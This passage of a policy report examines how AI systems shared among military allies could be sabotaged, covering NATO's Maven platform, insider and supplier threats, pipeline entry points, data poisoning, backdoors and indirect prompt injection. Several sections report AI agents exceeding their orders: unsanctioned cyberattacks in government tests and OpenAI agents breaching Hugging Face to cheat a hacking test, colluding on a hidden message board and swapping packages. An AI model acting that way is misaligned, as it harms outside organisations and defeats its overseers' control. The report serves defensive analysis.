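# Sabotage of AI systems shared among military allies: entry points, evidence and defences

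## What do allies share when they share an AI system?

Allied armed forces increasingly rely on the same artificial intelligence (AI) software. NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states, bought a common AI platform in 2025 and now runs it on its classified network. Researchers working for the American and British militaries have designed ways for several states to train one model together, and private firms sell models to many governments at once. States that conduct military operations together, whether under a standing alliance or for one mission, form a coalition. Its members (the partners) have a good reason to share AI systems because each sees only part of the area they operate in. However, a fault in a shared system, whether accidental or deliberate, can reach everyone who relies on it.

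How much harm such a person could do, and how likely a partner is to notice, depend first on what the partners share. They may share data, a finished model, only the model's answers, or a platform that contains all of these.

### How a model comes about

Suppose three partners on a peacekeeping mission each fly drones over their own sector and want software that finds vehicles in the images. Analysts first mark every vehicle in several thousand images and label it "tank", "truck" or "car". In training, a computer repeatedly runs the images through a program that contains millions of adjustable numbers, compares the program's answers with the analysts' labels, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. These numbers, called weights, determine what the finished model does. Nobody writes a rule for what a tank looks like, so an inspector who opens the model's file finds only long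 lists of numbers.

Like most armed forces, the partners would probably start with a base model, a general image model that a private firm has already trained on a very large collection of pictures. They would then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a few thousand pictures of their own. This saves a great deal of labour, but flaws in the base model can carry over into the detector. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the detector marks vehicles in new drone images, a stage engineers call inference.

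Even a small AI system can have many suppliers. *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2019) describes the parts of a demonstration system for coalition settings that classifies London traffic as congested or not. The city's transport authority supplies the training images, human annotators label them, and the developers crop and flip some to make more. In use, the system takes in live pictures and video and checks the speed of cars against the limits recorded in OpenStreetMap, a public map. Others may want to reuse the altered images, the labels and the trained model. Each can be passed on without its provenance, the record of where it came from and who changed it, and Barclay and colleagues warn that such intermediate products are harder to link back to the original sources.

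*Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019), a paper sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, divides the life of a model into three phases. In the learn phase, developers collect and prepare data, train the model and check its accuracy. In the infer phase, the model turns new inputs into outputs. In the act phase, a person or another machine uses those outputs to decide or act. The phases form a loop because the results of an action can help improve the model. Partners can cooperate in one phase without cooperating in the others. For example, two states might train a detector together without sharing what it finds.

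### What each form of sharing lets a partner inspect

The simplest arrangement is to pool the data. In what Verma and colleagues call the data-sharing mode, each partner sends its training images to a partner with enough computing power, which trains one model on all of them. In their example, the United States trains the model for itself, the United Kingdom and a fictional state named Kish. The partner doing the training can look at every image and label. Even if everyone is honest, the data will need many fixes, because one partner's cameras may record at a lower resolution than another's, and two armies may use different names for the same vehicle. Verma and colleagues propose a curator, software that converts all the data to common formats and labels and admits only data of sufficient quality and value.

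The other contributors know less than the host. Unless the host opens the pooled data to them, they know only what they sent and what model came back, and they must rely on the host's account of everything in between. The host's knowledge is also limited, because an image file alone is rarely enough to establish where and when someone recorded the scene, or who has handled the file since.

Partners often cannot or will not pool their data. Barclay and colleagues explain that large sets of imagery may be too big for the slow satellite links that forces use in the field, and that a very sharp image can reveal how good a partner's sensors are or where a camera is. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* describes the result inside NATO, where intelligence data remain scattered across national systems and allies share them selectively. It proposes common cloud infrastructure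 for processing, with each ally keeping ownership of its data.

The alternative is to exchange models. In the model-sharing mode of Verma and colleagues, each partner trains on its own images at home and sends out the resulting weights, and a server combines them. If one particular weight comes out as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 in the three partners' models, a plain average sets it to 0.5 in the joint model. In the usual version the server then returns the joint model, the partners train it further, and the cycle repeats, which works only if all of them use a model with the same internal layout. The general name for this is federated learning, and the rule that combines the contributions is the aggregation. (Verma and colleagues use "federated" for pooled data as well; most other writers do not.)

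A partner that receives a model in this way can examine the weights and test the model on its own images, but it cannot see the images and labels used to train it. An unusual model is weak evidence of foul play, because honest partners may train on very different data. Verma and colleagues give the example of three sites that measure the same electronic component under different conditions. Each site honestly arrives at a different curve, none of the curves describes the component fully, and naive averaging produces a poor fit. Swapping some of the data between sites works reasonably well, as does using each model only within the range that its data cover. In the drone example, a partner whose sector is all desert may likewise send weights quite unlike those of a partner in a forest.

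Partners who want to reveal still less can exchange only outputs. Each runs its own detector and reports, for example, two tanks at a given grid reference. The recipient can do little more than compare the report with its own sightings, because the sender keeps the model, the training data and often the original image. Here too, disagreement between two reports is weak evidence of sabotage. Verma and colleagues point out that even partners with identical models may reach different outputs if their inputs differ or if they view the same scene through different kinds of sensor. But sharing only outputs limits the damage, because a false report makes the recipient's picture of the battlefield less accurate without altering its detector, at least until somebody uses the reports as training data.

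In a fourth arrangement, one partner or a firm builds the system and supplies it to the rest. If the supplier hands over the weights, the recipients can run the model on their own machines, test it freely and fine-tune it, though they seldom learn exactly what went into its training. If the supplier keeps the model on its own servers, they see only their inputs and the model's outputs. NATO already buys advanced models from outside for its own defence. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports that the American firm OpenAI supplies NATO's core institutions with models that look for weaknesses in software and help investigate suspicious activity. According to the company, NATO has processed up to 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) a month in this work.

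Finally, partners can work on one platform that connects their existing databases and models and shows the results to everyone with the right permissions. Analysts from all three states would then see the vehicle detector's findings on the same map. Users can inspect whatever their permissions allow. The platform's operator can inspect far more, including the settings and the records of who did what, and the firm that wrote the software may be the only party that knows the code well. Such a platform can include every other form of sharing, and NATO's platform comes close to including them all.

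### The Maven Smart System NATO

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon established in 2017. *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), from the military communications association AFCEA, recounts that Google was the first contractor and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The American software firm Palantir later took over building the system. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) classes it as an AI-enabled decision support system. Such software organises data of all kinds into one body of knowledge and shares it with others. The data can range from sensor reports, troop positions and weather to social media and commercially purchased feeds. The software also produces findings for each user's role, lets users build their own displays, automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, and connects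 directly to existing systems. *Beyond Targeting* reports that, with the American version, 20 people in a US Army corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. Much besides the software changed in those two decades, but the comparison explains the demand for the system.

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which handles the alliance's information technology, closed the deal with Palantir on 25 March 2025, only six months after NATO had outlined what it wanted, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025) reports that there was no competing bidder and quotes an official who described the system as already active in nine NATO nations. The buyer was Allied Command Operations, which commands NATO's military operations from its headquarters, SHAPE,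 in Belgium. NATO's exercise centre in Norway, the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), called the software the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting and began training its own staff on it in August 2025.

On 22 June 2026 the system reached full technical operational capability, NATO's term for meeting all of the command's requirements. NATO's accreditation board separately cleared it for the alliance's classified network. The Joint Warfare Centre's announcement, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), mentions extensive testing, some of it during exercises, but gives no results on resistance to tampering. *Coalition Operations*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, puts the time to full security approval at one year and notes that accreditation can take 18 months on American networks. Forces News' *Melting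 the frozen middle* reports that by the end of November 2026 everyone in Allied Command Operations could use the system and all 32 member states had access. NATO still has little experience with it. In March 2026 the deputy commander of one of NATO's operational headquarters told Janes (2026) that the alliance was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

The platform's sources include NATO's joint targeting system, its intelligence services software and its operations-centre watch, according to Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the programme's head of AI, in AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. The same article puts the number of users above 10,000. In 2026 the programme's director, Colonel Arnel David, spoke of 15 connected systems. The Joint Warfare Centre says the platform "supports any AI model" and names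 the French firm Mistral AI and the American firm Meta as suppliers, with more to come. AFCEA reports that companies from France, Germany, Finland and the United Kingdom have connected their own products, and that NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups picked another ten prototypes from 425 submissions. Palantir's engineers provide the underlying software, and military staff build applications on top of it. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) puts the number of those applications above 50.

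A single answer on a commander's screen may depend on one nation's imagery, another's intelligence report, a French language model, an American platform and an application that a staff officer wrote last month. Few people, if any, can check all five.

NATO's answer to worries about control is ownership. David told AFCEA that the alliance owns all its data, keeps them on its own servers and controls every software update. This is the programme's own account, and a Palantir employee seconds it in the same article. Even if it is entirely accurate, the power to decide when to install an update is different from knowing what the update contains. (Whether to depend on Palantir at all is a matter of dispute, and Germany and France have kept Maven out of their own forces, according to UA.News' *Palantir says it cannot shut down Maven for NATO headquarters*.)

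The platform also enforces the conditions that nations attach to their data. Lubecke explains that if a state provides an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, a tag in the file keeps the image out of the targeting workflow, and cryptography ties such tags to the data. These controls protect a contributor against misuse by its allies, but they do little to protect the allies from a contributor that supplies false images, because a false image can still be correctly tagged.

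### What counts as sabotage

Sabotage is deliberate interference that makes a system fail, mislead or become unavailable. A separate Atlantic Council report argues that the weaknesses of military AI are the same in kind as familiar cyber risks, but that their consequences differ once an alliance depends on such systems. If that is right, the usual distinctions between sabotage and related concepts should also apply to military AI.

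The distinction between sabotage and error is the hardest to apply. A detector trained only on summer images may miss tanks in snow, whether its developers never collected winter images or an enemy removed them. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes how American forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article presents the case as an example of the danger of mixing secret and public data, but an enemy who wanted that outcome would have had reason to make it look like this kind of accident.

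Espionage is easier to distinguish from sabotage, because a spy who copies the detector's weights leaves the detector working as before, although the copy may help somebody prepare a later attack on it. Openly refusing service is not sabotage either. A partner that announces it will stop supplying imagery, or a firm that declines to renew a contract, may do serious harm, but the others know what they have lost and can plan around it. A partner that secretly degrades its imagery while claiming to supply it in full is committing sabotage, and so is an attacker who knocks the shared platform offline.

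Research on the subject often discusses data poisoning and backdoors. Data poisoning, which belongs to the learn phase, is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, for instance by relabelling some of one partner's tanks as trucks. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. A detector with a backdoor might do well on every test the partners run but still miss any vehicle with a certain pattern painted on its roof. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by altering the model's weights directly.

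In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or data feed, and a language model, the kind used to summarise reports and answer questions, follows them as it processes the text. The attacker needs no access to the model's training or weights. Someone who can insert a sentence into an intelligence report might cause the model to leave the most important item out of its summary. This works because the model receives its operator's instructions and the document as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them.

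## Who could sabotage a shared system, and from what position?

Altering a model's weights requires access to the model's file, which indirect prompt injection does not. A hostile outsider must therefore break in or recruit someone with access. A labeller, a supplier or an allied ministry already has legitimate access, and so does an AI agent, which is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks on its own.

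| Actor | Likely motive | What it can alter | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state working through a weaker partner | Weakening the whole coalition | Whatever that partner contributes or may edit | Need for inside knowledge; fear of retaliation |
| Insider in a partner's service | Grievance, money, recognition, pressure | Data, labels or settings within the person's duties | Vetting, divided duties, logs |
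| Supplier or its employee | Profit, a government's orders, conviction, grievance | Base model, code and updates, for many customers at once | Loss of business, the law, colleagues' checks |
| Partner government | Hiding its own activities, watching its allies | Its own contributions and any system it builds or hosts | Its own forces' reliance on the system; the cost of exposure |
| AI agent that exceeds its orders | None needed beyond the goal somebody assigned | Whatever its permissions and connections allow | Narrow permissions, isolation, monitoring |

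### A hostile state and the least protected partner

A state that wants to damage a coalition's jointly trained vehicle detector can target the partner with the poorest security, because every partner's contribution affects the same model weights.

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly tamper with the training data of adversaries such as China and Russia, so that their drones, for instance, would be more likely to misidentify American vehicles. He would run this as covert action, which under American law needs the president's formal approval and notice to Congress. Conti thinks a compromised engineer inside the adversary's programme would offer the best chance of success, though he calls this the hardest and riskiest method.

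The article gives Conti's personal views, is about adversaries rather than allies, and cites no actual operation of this kind. But he expects adversaries to work on the same methods, and he thinks the United States is especially exposed because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. Any coalition that pools its data is exposed at least through its use of foreign data.

The difficulty of attacking military AI might deter a hostile state. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, notes that a cyberattack on such systems requires prior intelligence about which datasets and processing centres to target, and that its effects are difficult to assess at the time. Fear of retaliation should also deter attacks, although perhaps not much while the rules remain vague. Kunertova says NATO needs to clarify, among other things, whether poisoning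 an adversary's data would count as an offensive cyber operation.

The best documented example of a hostile state reaching a coalition through a small member is the espionage of Herman Simm, a senior official in Estonia's defence ministry. He worked for Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, from 1995 until his arrest in September 2008. According to the Estonian Security Police's *Annual Review 2008*, he collected for the SVR at least 24 documents containing Estonian state secrets and at least 362 classified documents that foreign states and international organisations had entrusted to Estonia. His last Russian handler specifically wanted information about the computer and communication systems of NATO and the European Union.

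Estonia looked secure on paper when it joined NATO in 2004, because experts had checked its system for protecting secrets and found that it met the alliance's requirements. Foreign intelligence services can also get in through scientific bodies. The Irish news site Gript reports that Chinese intelligence recruited the Estonian marine scientist Kõuts in 2018, the year he became vice-president of the scientific committee of a NATO undersea research centre. He had held a NATO clearance for 14 years when the police arrested him, though according to the Estonian account he had passed on no confidential military information.

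### An insider in a partner's service

The court convicted Simm of treason for collecting secrets and passing them on, and the Estonian account mentions no system that he altered. His career is still useful evidence for a study of sabotage, because a saboteur would need the same kind of position and would have to pass the same checks.

Simm had been a policeman in Soviet Estonia and an informant for the KGB, the Soviet security service. He became head of independent Estonia's police in December 1994 and lost the post the following May. The ministry of defence hired him in August 1995, and the SVR recruited him that year. The Estonian Security Police attribute his treason to resentment at his dismissal, a craving for recognition, and money. The SVR promised him the shoulder patches of a major general, which he later called a "fairy tale", and paid him at least 1.3 million Estonian kroons,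 about €83,000. History News Network's *New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy* recounts that in February 2006 he went to the presidential palace to accept Estonia's Order of the White Star for services to the nation.

By then Simm headed the ministry's security department and was Estonia's National Security Authority. In NATO's system, the holder of that post exchanges secret information with the alliance and issues the certificates that allow other officials to see it. An insider in such a post can give accomplices access as well as misuse his own. In an AI programme, he might clear an engineer or labelling contractor who then sabotages the system.

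Vetting did not stop him. The Security Police had ten days for the first check and found nothing that would bar him, and later checks raised no doubts. Refusing a clearance also required reasons that would stand up in court. The Security Police conclude that no background check can guarantee a person's future loyalty, which seems right even though they had their own record to defend.

The remaining protection has to come from the way people work. Kunertova recommends limiting the number of people who can access a base model's parameters and keeping training clearly separate from operational use. This should help against someone who wants to edit the parameters, but it does less against an analyst whose job is to label vehicles and who can pass off a false label as a mistake. However, false labels stay in the dataset, where a colleague may find them years later, whereas a spy who copies documents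 leaves no such trace in the originals.

A classified NATO report judged Simm the "most damaging" spy in the alliance's history, according to *The damage done by Simm is now said to be considerable* in Maclean's. The SVR was already paying Simm, a cleared and trusted official, and could have asked him to corrupt a shared model instead of passing secrets.

### A supplier or one of its employees

A firm that trains a base model can change it before any partner sees it, and a firm that maintains the model can change it with each update. One change may reach every customer. An employee who trains models or writes updates has some of the same power, and could have any of Simm's motives. The firm is probably deterred most by the prospect of losing its government business if caught. An employee risks prison, and also has to get the change past colleagues.

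In 2026 American courts had to decide when a government may treat a supplier as such a danger. The case concerned Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that the department formally designated the firm a supply-chain risk in early March, after negotiations failed. Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive this label, which is more often given to foreign adversaries. Defence contractors now have to certify that they do not use its models in their military work.

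The government relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), 10 U.S.C. § 3252 concerns an adversary that may sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems, while 41 U.S.C. § 4713 covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology.

Anthropic won under the narrower statute. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found in August that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation. Lin saw no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

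The Pentagon won under the broader one on 25 September 2026, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that because Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would change the model's design to block tasks the department considers authorised and necessary. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work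 for the department, but other federal agencies may still use it. The California order was still in effect on the day of the ruling, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

A restriction that a supplier announces is not sabotage by the definition used here, but a secret change to the same model would be, and the supplier could make it with the same access. Partners who cannot see inside a firm cannot check its motives, so they have some reason to ask what the firm could do, as the majority did. However, any firm that trains or updates a model can manipulate it. A test based on ability alone may justify precautions against all suppliers, but it gives partners little help in deciding which ones to avoid.

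### A partner government

An ally may have its own reasons to corrupt a shared system. A government that secretly arms one side in a civil war, for example, might want the peacekeepers' vehicle detector to miss its convoys. It could mislabel the images it contributes or, if it hosts the training, alter the model.

Governments have secretly rigged equipment used by friendly states before. The American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG through intermediaries. The Swiss company made cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Miller (2020) revealed the operation in *The intelligence coup of the century*, a Washington Post article that drew on the CIA's own history of it. According to the version published in the Daily Herald, the CIA and the National Security Agency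 (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, controlled almost everything about the company from 1970 onwards. Together with the Germans, they decided on staff, designed the technology, weakened the cipher algorithms and chose which customers to pursue.

More than 60 countries bought the machines, including Greece and Italy, according to the University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon*. The German broadcaster DW names Italy and Spain among the NATO partners whose messages the two services monitored. The owners sabotaged the machines for espionage, making them fail to protect the messages that customers had bought them to protect.

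Most of the company's employees knew nothing about its owners. One engineer, Peter Frutiger, suspected German involvement. While dealing with complaints in Damascus, he fixed weaknesses in Syria's machines, apparently without permission. The NSA then complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic traffic, and the chief executive fired Frutiger in 1977, according to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6*. His repair is a rare documented case of a supplier's employee secretly changing what a military or diplomatic product does, although his change made the product more secure.

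Partners also cannot rely entirely on a minister's word, because a minister who has not been told of a problem could assure an ally in good faith that nothing is wrong. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which summarises a Swiss parliamentary committee's findings, Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 who owned Crypto AG and used that knowledge to decrypt foreign messages, but did not inform the responsible minister.

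A shared AI system gives partners some protection that Crypto's customers lacked. The CIA did not have to send its own secrets through the rigged machines, but a government that sabotages a shared detector may endanger its own soldiers. A backdoor weakens this restraint because it spares the government's own forces most of the time. Exposure remains a serious deterrent, since the government could lose access to everything else the allies share.

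### An agent that exceeds its orders

An AI agent may interfere with a system without anyone intending harm, by taking a forbidden step towards a goal someone gave it. On a military platform, such an agent could change anything its permissions allow, perhaps including data that other models depend on. This interference is hard to classify as either sabotage or error, because it may look planned even though no person planned it.

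The evidence comes from tests of commercial models. On 28 September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it takes from others, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the model stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor. These statements could both be true, because the results may differ between sets of tests. Not all the incidents were simulated. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute identified 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during an evaluation, including attacks on real people and organisations, though it knew of no real-world harm. In July 2026, during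 another evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says that in the British tests the institute had given the agents live internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. The results therefore show what a capable model may do with few restrictions, but they are a poor guide to how often it would do so on a well-isolated military network.

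### Are people the weakest point, and is the danger new?

Kunertova's study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, is the most direct attempt to rank these dangers for NATO. NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist was a partner in the study and funded it. Kunertova reviewed public documents and interviewed experts, tested the resulting assumptions at a closed, unclassified workshop in Washington, and then wrote scenarios of future warfare. The workshop discussed autonomous weapons and a decision-support system.

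The interviewees and participants ranked people as the most vulnerable element of military AI, followed by data and algorithms, and then computing power. This ranking reflects their judgement rather than a count of incidents, and Kunertova does not say how many people took part. The human weaknesses she lists are targeted phishing, other forms of deception, biased thinking and the loss of skills as machines take over tasks. These mostly describe honest people who fall for a deception or trust a machine too much. Training staff to recognise a suspicious e-mail will not solve the separate problem of a traitor like Simm.

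The same experts said the four most likely actions against military AI were blinding the sensors, confusing the algorithms with misinformation, cutting undersea cables, and spying in suppliers' laboratories. Poisoning the training data is not among them, although the study discusses it elsewhere.

Kunertova also claims that the weaknesses of military AI are not new in kind. She seems to be right about the attackers and how they get in. Disloyal officials, rigged products and badly protected allies all threatened coalitions long before machine learning. Crypto's customers even faced something like a backdoor, since the product they bought appeared to work but contained a weakness known only to its makers.

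Sabotage is harder to remove from a trained model than from ordinary software. A patient expert with access to a program's code can in principle find the malicious instructions and delete them. A trained model has no such instructions to delete, because the hidden behaviour may be spread across many weights that the model also needs for its legitimate work. An attacker can plant that behaviour without breaking into anything, by contributing training images through the normal channel.

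Indirect prompt injection resembles an older attack in which a visitor to a website types text that its database runs as a command. Programmers can largely prevent that attack by sending commands and text to the database separately, but language models offer no equally reliable separation. An AI agent that disobeys its instructions resembles an earlier threat too, the computer worm that spreads further than its author intended, although an agent can devise new steps instead of repeating fixed ones.

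Whether any of this counts as a new kind of vulnerability depends on how broadly the categories are defined. If the only categories are theft, corruption and loss of service, no attack on a computer will ever be new. Partners who have to inspect and repair a model need finer categories, and under those, attacks on AI do differ from other attacks on computers. Kunertova's own study identifies one difference when it warns that the complexity of military AI makes foreign interference hard to distinguish from ordinary failure.

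As of October 2026, no known public source confirms that anyone has deliberately poisoned a military model shared by allies. Neither Kunertova nor Conti cites such a case, though both would have had good reason to. Perhaps it has never happened, since few such models have been in service for long. But Simm went undetected for 13 years, and Miller's article appeared half a century after the CIA began to control Crypto AG. An ally that found a poisoned model might also prefer to keep it secret.

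## Where can sabotage enter between the sensor and the commander?

Suppose a drone from one of the three peacekeeping partners photographs a truck-mounted missile launcher. The image can influence a commander in two ways. Within minutes, the vehicle detector may mark the launcher on a shared map, and the platform may recommend sending a patrol. Over the following months, the image may also help train the next version of the detector.

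*Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) gives the example of an attacker who alters drone imagery to disguise a mobile launcher. Altering the live feed hides one launcher on one day, but altering enough training images could teach the detector to overlook launchers of that type wherever they appear. Saltini's worst case is a system that mistakes friendly forces for hostile ones.

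On the longer route the image, or what the model has learned from it, goes through eleven steps.

| Step | Who usually controls it | What tampering would change | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The partner that flies the drone | What the image shows, or its recorded time and place | A partner with its own view of the scene |
| Labelling | That partner's analysts or a contractor | What the model learns to call a launcher | A second person who labels the same image |
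| Format conversion | The host of the training, or a software firm | Resolution, coordinates or vehicle names, for many images at once | The contributor, if it can inspect the converted files |
| Curation | The host | Which images the model never sees | A contributor that can look for its own images in the final set |
| Base model | A private firm | Behaviour that every model built on it may inherit | The firm's staff; customers only through testing |
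| Fine-tuning | The host or a contractor | The weights | Someone who repeats the training and compares the results |
| Packaging | Engineers who run the build server | The code around the model, or the model file itself | Someone who compares the package with the approved files |
| Update | The supplier writes it; the platform's operator installs it | Anything the operator tested earlier | An operator that tests again before installing |
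| Permissions | The platform's administrators | Who can read, alter or delete data | An auditor whose logs the administrators cannot edit |
| Display | The author of the application | Which detections the commander sees, and how certain they look | A user who opens the original image |
| Feedback | Analysts who confirm or correct detections | The labels for the next training round | A reviewer with independent evidence of what was there |

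Format conversion may be the most efficient of these steps to tamper with. If one army labels launchers "artillery" and another labels them "launcher", somebody has to translate the labels before joint training can begin. A person who changes one line of the translation, so that "artillery" becomes "truck", relabels every launcher the first army has contributed without altering an image or an original label.

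Private firms may control this step. The US Army is building a platform called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) to combine information from its separate battlefield systems. MeriTalk's *Army Taps Anduril to Lead Data Layer for NGC2* (2026) reports that the firm Raft provides the tools that transform the data. The defence company Anduril and its partner Palantir provide software deployment tools and the network that carries the data.

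Retraining a detector on images that analysts have reviewed can make earlier sabotage worse. Analysts correct the detections they see, so they will probably remove a false launcher from the map, but a launcher that the detector has missed never appears on their screens. If the image then goes into the next training set with the launcher unlabelled, the new model is again trained to treat the launcher as background.

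### What a coalition adds

A single army can catch many false labels by having a second person relabel a sample of the images. Partners with different labelling rules lose much of that protection. If honest labellers disagree about 1 image in 100, reviewers who relabel 500 images should find about 5 mismatches. A saboteur who changes another 2 labels in 100 would raise the count to about 15, which would almost never happen by chance. But if two nations already disagree about 10 images in 100 because their definitions differ, the same sabotage raises the count from about 50 to about 60, and chance alone moves it by 10 or more in roughly one sample out of six. The partners could review far more images, but agreeing on what counts as a launcher would probably take less work.

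Partners also remove information on purpose. A state may share an image without saying where or with what sensor it was taken. This protects the source, but it also removes the details an ally would need to trace a suspicious image. A saboteur would want to remove the same details, and in a coalition their absence would not look odd.

The tags that enforce national conditions on NATO's platform do not fill this gap, because a tag can control how people use an image without revealing where it came from.

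The partners' defences also differ, and good security at a later stage does not repair earlier damage. If an intruder falsifies labels at the smallest partner's labelling contractor, a well-guarded training centre will keep the false labels along with the true ones.

No one sees the whole path from sensor to commander, so each partner or firm may honestly report that its own part works. A coalition could test how well it can trace that path by picking one recommendation at random and asking its members to follow it back to the original images. If the trace takes three weeks, or stops at a partner that refuses to answer, an investigation of real sabotage would face the same delay or refusal.

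### Should armed forces use commercial base models at all?

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that building on commercial base models gives adversaries more ways to attack military systems. In their view, existing reviews can deal with an AI system's code and chips, which are familiar, but the training data set AI apart because they determine how the system behaves. Commercial firms gather much of their data from the public internet, where an adversary can publish as easily as anyone else.

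The adversary can also practise attacks on the same base model. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that some attacks need only a model's answers to extract its training data or imitate it, so keeping the weights secret offers limited protection. They conclude that it may be necessary to separate military AI from commercial base models.

How practical separation is depends on the job. It looks feasible for the vehicle detector, because the partners could train a small image model entirely on their own pictures, though they would have to label many more of them. Khlaaf and colleagues maintain that models built for one military purpose are also more effective at it. Practising on the base model may help an attacker less than it seems, because fine-tuning changes the weights, so a trick that fools the original may fail on the adapted version.

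A language model that summarises reports in a dozen languages is much harder to replace. It needs an enormous amount of text, and few NATO members could pay for the training. The others would depend on whichever ally built the model, swapping a commercial supplier for a government one. Separation would also leave labelling, conversion, packaging and every later step as exposed as before. Separation seems worth the cost for a few narrow systems that help to select targets, but not as a general rule.

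### What the Hugging Face breach reached

Many developers get base models from Hugging Face, a main source of open models, whose weights anyone may download. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat in a test of their hacking ability. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number that joined the attack at 700.

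According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face. They obtained credentials for the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed the code in one private repository and submitted the change as a draft, but nobody merged or released it.

The agents do not seem to have altered any hosted model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company said it had verified that its published software packages were clean. In a later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company identified five customer datasets that the agents had accessed, all apparently connected with the test, and found no effect on other customers'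 models or datasets.

These findings come from the two companies, though both brought in outside security specialists. METR and Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, studied how the agents behaved. Greenblatt says the scope they agreed with OpenAI did not include the extent of the security compromise.

The intact models offer little reassurance, because the agents were looking for test answers and had little reason to alter anyone's model. A saboteur with similar access might have tried. The agents also found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, and OpenAI says that the accounts had permission to write to the platform. An attacker with credentials like these might be able to replace a model in its owner's name without breaking into Hugging Face's own systems.

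A partner that has copied a model to its own network is safe from later changes at the source until it downloads a new version. It therefore needs to be most careful at the first download and at each update. Even then, it may download a counterfeit, which an attacker can publish without altering the genuine version. In 2026 the security company HiddenLayer discovered a counterfeit of a small OpenAI tool on Hugging Face, with a script that installed data-stealing software on Windows computers.

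### Code libraries and build servers

Running a model also requires running a lot of code written by other people. The package that contains the vehicle detector might use one library (a ready-made collection of code) to open image files and another to do the arithmetic. A saboteur who controlled the image library could blur part of every picture before the detector received it. Inspecting the weights would not reveal this, because nobody had changed them. Established software security probably helps more here than anywhere else on the path, since reviewers can read a library's code.

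The build server combines the code, the libraries and the model file into the package that users install, and an update server then distributes it. A review of the original code does not catch tampering at this stage, because users receive something other than what the reviewers approved. A digital signature does not reveal changes made before signing.

A saboteur can replace software without changing its name. From 9 July, OpenAI's agents tampered with the store of software packages that the company kept for its own research, so that a request for a trusted package could have returned one they had prepared under the same name. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any other machine had fetched or run the false package. A military operator who approves "version 12 of the detector" could likewise receive altered software unless the approval covers the exact contents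 of the file.

### Administrator accounts and the US Army's memo

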